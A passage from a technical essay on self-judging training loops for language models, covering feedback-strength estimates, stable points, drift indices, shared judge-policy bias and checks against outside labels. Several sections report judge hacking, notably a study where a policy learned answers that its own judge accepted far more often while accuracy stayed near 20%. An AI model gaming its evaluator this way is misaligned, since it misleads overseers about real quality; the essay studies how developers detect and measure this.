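Drifting agreement is therefore a sign of judge sensitivity in the broad sense, since the judge's effect on the model depends on the model's current behavior. Agreement can drift even when the judge's weights are fixed. For example, if a frozen judge simply favors detailed answers and the risky answers are more detailed at first, its agreement with risk is positive. If training then makes the cautious answers the more detailed ones, the agreement turns negative.

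The condition for a moving judge is $\varepsilon\beta+\kappa<\gamma$. Drift under a frozen judge belongs to the data term $\varepsilon\beta$, and only changes in the judge's own scoring count towards $\kappa$. At least some of the runs in *Value Dynamics* used the unmodified original model as the judge, so all of their drift came from changes in the answers. When a model judges itself, both effects are present, and the agreement figures alone are not enough to separate them.

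## Measurements that separate a good stable point from a bad one

Spread and agreement predict which way a trait will move, but not whether the change is an improvement. To assess the stable point itself, developers can combine several other tests. The easiest to run need only the training record, and the most informative need people, test programs or real outcomes.

### Feedback strength from successive updates

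In the linear case that Hardt analyses, each round of retraining gives

$$f_{t+1}=a+s\,f_t,$$

where $f_t$ is the current model's prediction, $s$ is the feedback strength, and $a$ is the part of the outcome that the model does not influence. Subtracting one round from the next removes $a$, so each change is $s$ times the one before. Two consecutive updates are therefore enough to find $s$.

In the one-number loop, answers grow from 200 words to 210 and then 219. The changes are 10 and 9, and their ratio, 0.9, is the judge's lean $s$. At that ratio, the changes will total $10/(1-0.9)=100$ words, so the loop will settle at 300. Developers can calculate this after two rounds, although the loop needs 44 to cover 99% of the distance. If training includes an anchor of weight $\lambda$, the ratio is $s/(1+\lambda)$, and multiplying it by $1+\lambda$ recovers $s$. Hardt gives the same correction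 for a penalty on large predictions.

A linear loop settles if its ratio is between −1 and 1, but the ratio doesn't measure bias. In this loop it is 0.9 whether the judge favours an extra 10 words or an extra 100, and whether the answers are getting better or worse.

Hardt's main result is more optimistic. With a strong enough penalty, retraining converges to a multiple of $a$, which Hardt calls the stable signal, even if the model's own influence is much larger. If clicks on a platform depend 90% on the display ranking and 10% on the quality of the items, repeated retraining ranks the items by quality. In a self-judging loop, however, the stable signal may not be quality. In the one-number loop it is the sum $(1-s)q+b$, or 30 words, of which 20 come from the best length and 10 from the judge's constant bias.

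The ratio is also easy to misread in practice:

- **Noise.** With a random error of 5 words per round, changes of 10 and 9 words are hard to tell apart from chance. After the loop has settled, only noise is left, and a ratio estimated from many rounds comes out near −0.05 instead of 0.9.
- **A changing judge.** Suppose the lean rises from 0.90 to 0.92 after the first round of a run that starts at 500 words. The lengths are then 500, 480 and 467.6, and the ratio is 0.62. The feedback has become stronger, but the estimate has fallen.
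- **Pooled data.** Hardt also studies language models trained on a mixture of real text and their own output. If 10% of each round's data is real and developers discard old data, the gap to the real text halves about every seven rounds. If they keep everything, halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. The ratio creeps towards 1, although the loop still converges.
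- **Many dimensions.** When quantities influence one another, developers need about as many independent updates as there are quantities. This is impossible for billions of weights, so they would have to track a few traits, such as length.

### Intervals for the stable point

Predicting the resting point from the ratio magnifies errors. If developers measure 0.95 instead of 0.9, the forecast in the one-number loop moves from 300 words to 400. Gao and colleagues show how to attach proper confidence intervals to a retraining loop. They estimate the local feedback strength $g$ from the data and carry the uncertainty forward. With a single parameter, the variance after each round is

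$$v_{t+1}=g^2v_t+\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the new sampling variance. This gives an interval for where exact retraining would be after the same number of rounds. To cover the stable point as well, they widen the interval by the largest distance that could still remain, $B(\varepsilon\beta/\gamma)^t$, where $B$ bounds the initial distance.

One of their experiments simulates a lender whose interest rates change who applies for loans. In another, a small router learns to send questions to a fast or a slow mode of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model whose weights stay fixed. For each question, the router draws five modes at random and the model answers in each. A fixed formula gives each answer 1 point if it is correct and subtracts 0.1 per thousand tokens. The mode that produced the highest-scoring answer becomes the router's next training label. The table shows how often nominal 95% confidence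 intervals contained the stable point.

| | Lending, strong feedback | Language-model routing |
|---|---|---|
| Measured feedback strength | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Train once, without retraining | 4.4% | 84.9% |
| Retrain, count only the latest round's error | 92.1% | 98.6% |
| Retrain, count inherited error too | 96.6% | 98.6% |

The router's feedback was so weak that inherited error made almost no difference. In a long one-parameter loop, a feedback strength of 0.07 widens the interval by about 0.2%, a strength of 0.57 by about 20%, and the lean of 0.9 in the one-number loop by a factor of 2.3. The full calculation would matter far more for a self-judging loop with a strong lean than it did for the router.

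The router's average utility rose slightly, from 0.483 to 0.500, but its scoring formula never changed, so the experiment does not test a judge that changes. The method also requires a strongly convex loss and a known limit on $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, neither of which is available for a whole language model. Even a perfect interval only locates the stable point. For example, knowing that answers will settle between 295 and 305 words does not show whether 200 words would be better.

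### Splitting a rise in the self-score

Suppose a model's average self-score rises from 6.0 to 8.0. If developers have kept a copy of the old judge, they can let it score the new answers. If it gives them 6.5, then 0.5 points of the rise come from the answers and 1.5 from the change in the judge. Letting the new judge score the old answers completes the comparison (all figures invented):

| | Old answers | New answers |
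|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| New judge | 7.2 | 8.0 |

The new judge scores the old answers 1.2 points higher than the old judge did, and the new answers 1.5 points higher. The 1.2-point increase shared by both doesn't change which answer wins a preference pair. The extra 0.3 points for the new answers show that the judge has moved towards the model's new habits, which can change winners in later rounds. This 0.3-point difference equals the sum $a_1+a_2$ from the test in which two versions of a model grade each other.

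*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) uses a similar crossing during training, where an evaluator is trained further on answers from either the original policy or the updated one. Training on the updated policy's answers gave larger gains, while further training on the original policy's answers could make the evaluator worse.

The split has a serious weakness, because training can produce answers that fool the old judge too. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about grade-school maths answers, using an answer format that suppressed reasoning and so kept accuracy low. Over two rounds, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then gave the new answers to a frozen copy of the starting judge. On a subset of 128 questions, this copy accepted 65%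 of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, although the number of wrong answers had barely changed. A split based on this judge would attribute most of the rise to changes in the answers, even though they had become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

A control run can show whether the judge's reward is causing poor results. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with the same data and algorithm, the judge's scores did not inflate and accuracy rose by 3 points. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) shows why such a control is necessary. Two small models made no clear progress in accuracy under a judge's reward. With a reward for correct answers, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judge's reward had limited its accuracy. The smaller model still showed no detectable gain, so its lack of progress could not be attributed to the judge's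 reward.

### Training from several starting points

If a loop is a contraction, runs from different starting points must approach each other. Developers can test this by training two or more models that differ clearly in some trait and measuring the gap between them each round. In the one-number loop, runs that start at 200 and 500 words are 300 words apart, then 270, then 243.

This test can work where the ratio from a single run fails. Hardt shows that changes in outside conditions cancel in the difference between the two runs if they affect both runs in the same way. If the lean rises from 0.90 to 0.92 after the first round, the gap between the runs goes from 300 to 270 to 248.4 words. Dividing each gap by the previous one gives 0.90 and then 0.92, the correct lean for each round.

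If runs from different starting points end in different places, the starting point matters, as it does when a model locks into its most common answer. Some of these resting points must also be worse than others, unless the differences don't affect quality. Agreement between runs is harder to interpret, because a bias shared by every run can produce it. The one-number loop reaches 300 words from every start because the judge has the same bias each time.

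In Zhou's main experiment, three runs with different random seeds ended with almost the same gap between acceptance and accuracy, about 74 points. When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B instead, the judge's scores inflated in three of five runs. Repeated runs can therefore reveal a problem only if some of them avoid it.

Runs from the same model may also make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language-model judges err on the same examples. They estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

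$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between their errors. In their main panel of ten judges, the correlation was 0.21, so the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. If runs of a self-judging loop are equally correlated, five runs are worth about two independent ones, and no number of runs is worth three.

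Starting from different companies' models helps less than one might expect. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each about 92% accurate on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes.

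### Drift from the starting model

Another approach is to stop a loop when the model has moved too far from its starting point. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, combine four kinds of change into a Goal Drift Index between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.38 for meaning, 0.29 for the overall distribution of answers, 0.21 for format and 0.12 for vocabulary. They chose the weights and a threshold of 0.44 using a small set of tasks on which people had labelled drift.

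They tested the index on Qwen3-8B, which revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. A task stopped early if its answer violated all its explicit constraints, if the estimated risk of losing earlier gains became too high, or if quality changed by less than 0.01 for three cycles. Quality rose by 18% on code, 17% on maths and 4% on truthfulness, with an average index of 0.32 to 0.35. In one place the paper reports that 27.5% of tasks converged, but in another it reports 91.5%. Its count of 173 out of 189 matches the second figure.

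Sahoo and colleagues also propose a recurrence for the expected drift $\Delta_c$ after cycle $c$:

$$\Delta_{c+1}\approx L\,(\Delta_c+\mu),\qquad\text{with limit}\quad\frac{L\mu}{1-L}\quad\text{if } L<1.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average gain in quality per cycle, and $L$ relates changes in quality to drift. With $\mu=0.01$, the limit is 0.09 for $L=0.9$ but 0.49, above the threshold, for $L=0.98$. This growth resembles that of the factor $1/(1-s)$ in the one-number loop. The paper assumes this recurrence instead of deriving it, and the recurrence oddly implies that drift should fall back to zero once quality stops improving. In the experiments, drift rose early and then stayed at roughly 0.35 to 0.40.

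A larger difficulty is that good training also moves a model away from its start. If developers of the one-number loop stopped any run that drifted by more than 150 words, the run that starts at 500 words would stop near 350, while it was still improving. The run that starts at the correct 200 words would drift by only 100 to its bad resting point, so it would not be stopped. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their index can't reveal a problem the starting model already has. Their evidence that quality improved comes from code tests and answer keys, not from the drift index.

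### Why the record alone cannot reveal a shared bias

The tests so far measure how a loop moves. Two loops can move identically and still end at stable points of different quality, as the following pair shows.

| | Loop A | Loop B |
|---|---|---|
| Best length | 200 words | 300 words |
| Judge's constant bias | 10 words | 0 |
| Judge's target for a model at length $\theta$ | $30+0.9\,\theta$ | $30+0.9\,\theta$ |
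| Resting point | 300 words | 300 words |
| Final error | 100 words | 0 |

From the same start, both loops produce the same answers, scores, ratios and gaps between runs, and old judges give new answers the same scores in both. Developers therefore cannot tell from these data which loop they have, however many rounds or starting points they use. **Measurements made wholly inside the loop cannot identify a bias that the judge and the policy share.** Developers need some information about the best length that does not come from the model.

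Logical consistency checks can supply a little of this information. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error. If both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their verdicts can't be distinguished from correct ones without labels. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they both also accept the true one. The check then certifies 6 shared errors and misses 4. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts alone cannot guarantee more than this.

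This check finds fewer errors as a judge becomes more consistent, even if the judge becomes no more accurate. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas and used the same weights to judge the arguments in pairs. On ambiguous dilemmas in a separate test, the trained model changed its verdict with the order of the options 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3% before training. But its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

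### Checking a sample against outside labels

A direct way to look for a shared bias is to label a random sample of the current policy's answers in every round and compare the labels with the judge's verdicts. With 400 labels and 80% agreement, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{400}}=0.02,$$

or 2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 84%. The difference between two such samples has a standard error of 2.8 points. A fall of 2 points in one round could easily be chance, but the same fall in each of five rounds would stand out.

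A judge's overall agreement with the labels can be misleading. If 80% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with 80% of the labels. Developers should therefore measure separately how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Each rate is then estimated from fewer labels. With 80 wrong answers in the sample, a false acceptance rate near 50% has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points.

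These two rates make it possible to estimate accuracy on a much larger unlabelled set. If the judge accepts a share $p$ of all answers, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{p-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the shares of right and wrong answers that it accepts. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates both rates from a small labelled sample and uses them in a statistical test with a controlled rate of false alarms.

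Zhou's figures show why developers need to measure the rates again in each round. Before training, the judge accepted 96.4% of right answers, 65.1% of wrong ones and 71.6% overall, from which the formula correctly gives an accuracy of 21%. After training, it accepted 93.8% overall. With the old rates, the formula would give an accuracy of 92%, but the true figure was 20%. By then the judge accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones, so even with fresh rates, a one-point error in $p$ would shift the estimate by about 17 points. Zhou points out that acceptance can exceed accuracy by at most the policy's error rate, so if a policy is right 90% of the time, a judge can overstate its accuracy by no more than 10 points.

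The labelled sample should contain the model's latest answers. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested their judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people. On the pairs it could decide both before and after training, it picked the argument people preferred 82.4% of the time before training and 82.2% after. The share of pairs it left undecided rose from 34% to 47%. This is good evidence that the judge had not become less accurate on human arguments, but the test did not measure its accuracy on the arguments the policy had learned to write. Chu and colleagues likewise scored their judge on a fixed benchmark in every round, and found the largest gain, 3.7 points, in chat and almost none in safety.

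Developers also need to keep the labels out of training. Zhou's answer key never appeared in a prompt or a reward. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) shows why more than one test is useful. A model trained together with its reward improved on unseen problems from the benchmark that supplied its training data, but the gain was brief and did not carry over to a second benchmark. Developers could not have learned this from the pass rate during training. The Model Collapse Step is also an outside measurement, since finding it requires true answers.

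A few hundred human labels can correct many automatic scores, but less reliably when the judges producing those scores are near copies of each other. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) simulated panels of 20 judges that shared one bias. With 100 or 400 human labels, its method could estimate human ratings well even when the judges' preferences were the opposite of people's. With 400 labels, the error roughly doubled in the worst case, when the judges were nearly identical and measured something unrelated to what people valued. Successive versions of one self-judging model may be close to that case.

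Labels are also needed to tell whether a suspected bias is really a bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrected judges for favouring long answers, which helped when human raters did not share that preference. On a set of news summaries, where people also rated longer ones higher, the method found 43% of the best summaries with the correction, down from 52% without it. In the one-number loop, developers who assume that 300 words is too long would improve loop A but damage loop B.

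Developers can get outside evidence from human ratings, but also by running code, checking a proof, or waiting to see whether advice worked. The evidence should not repeat the judge's mistakes, so a second language model is often a poor source. In Zhou's experiment, a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers, even though acceptance required a unanimous vote.

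Changing how the judge works was more effective. Qwen3-4B accepted 72% of the policy's wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the result, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. This worked because the judge was allowed to reason and could solve 93% of the problems itself. On programming problems, the same instruction made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge less reliable, because most of its own solutions were wrong.
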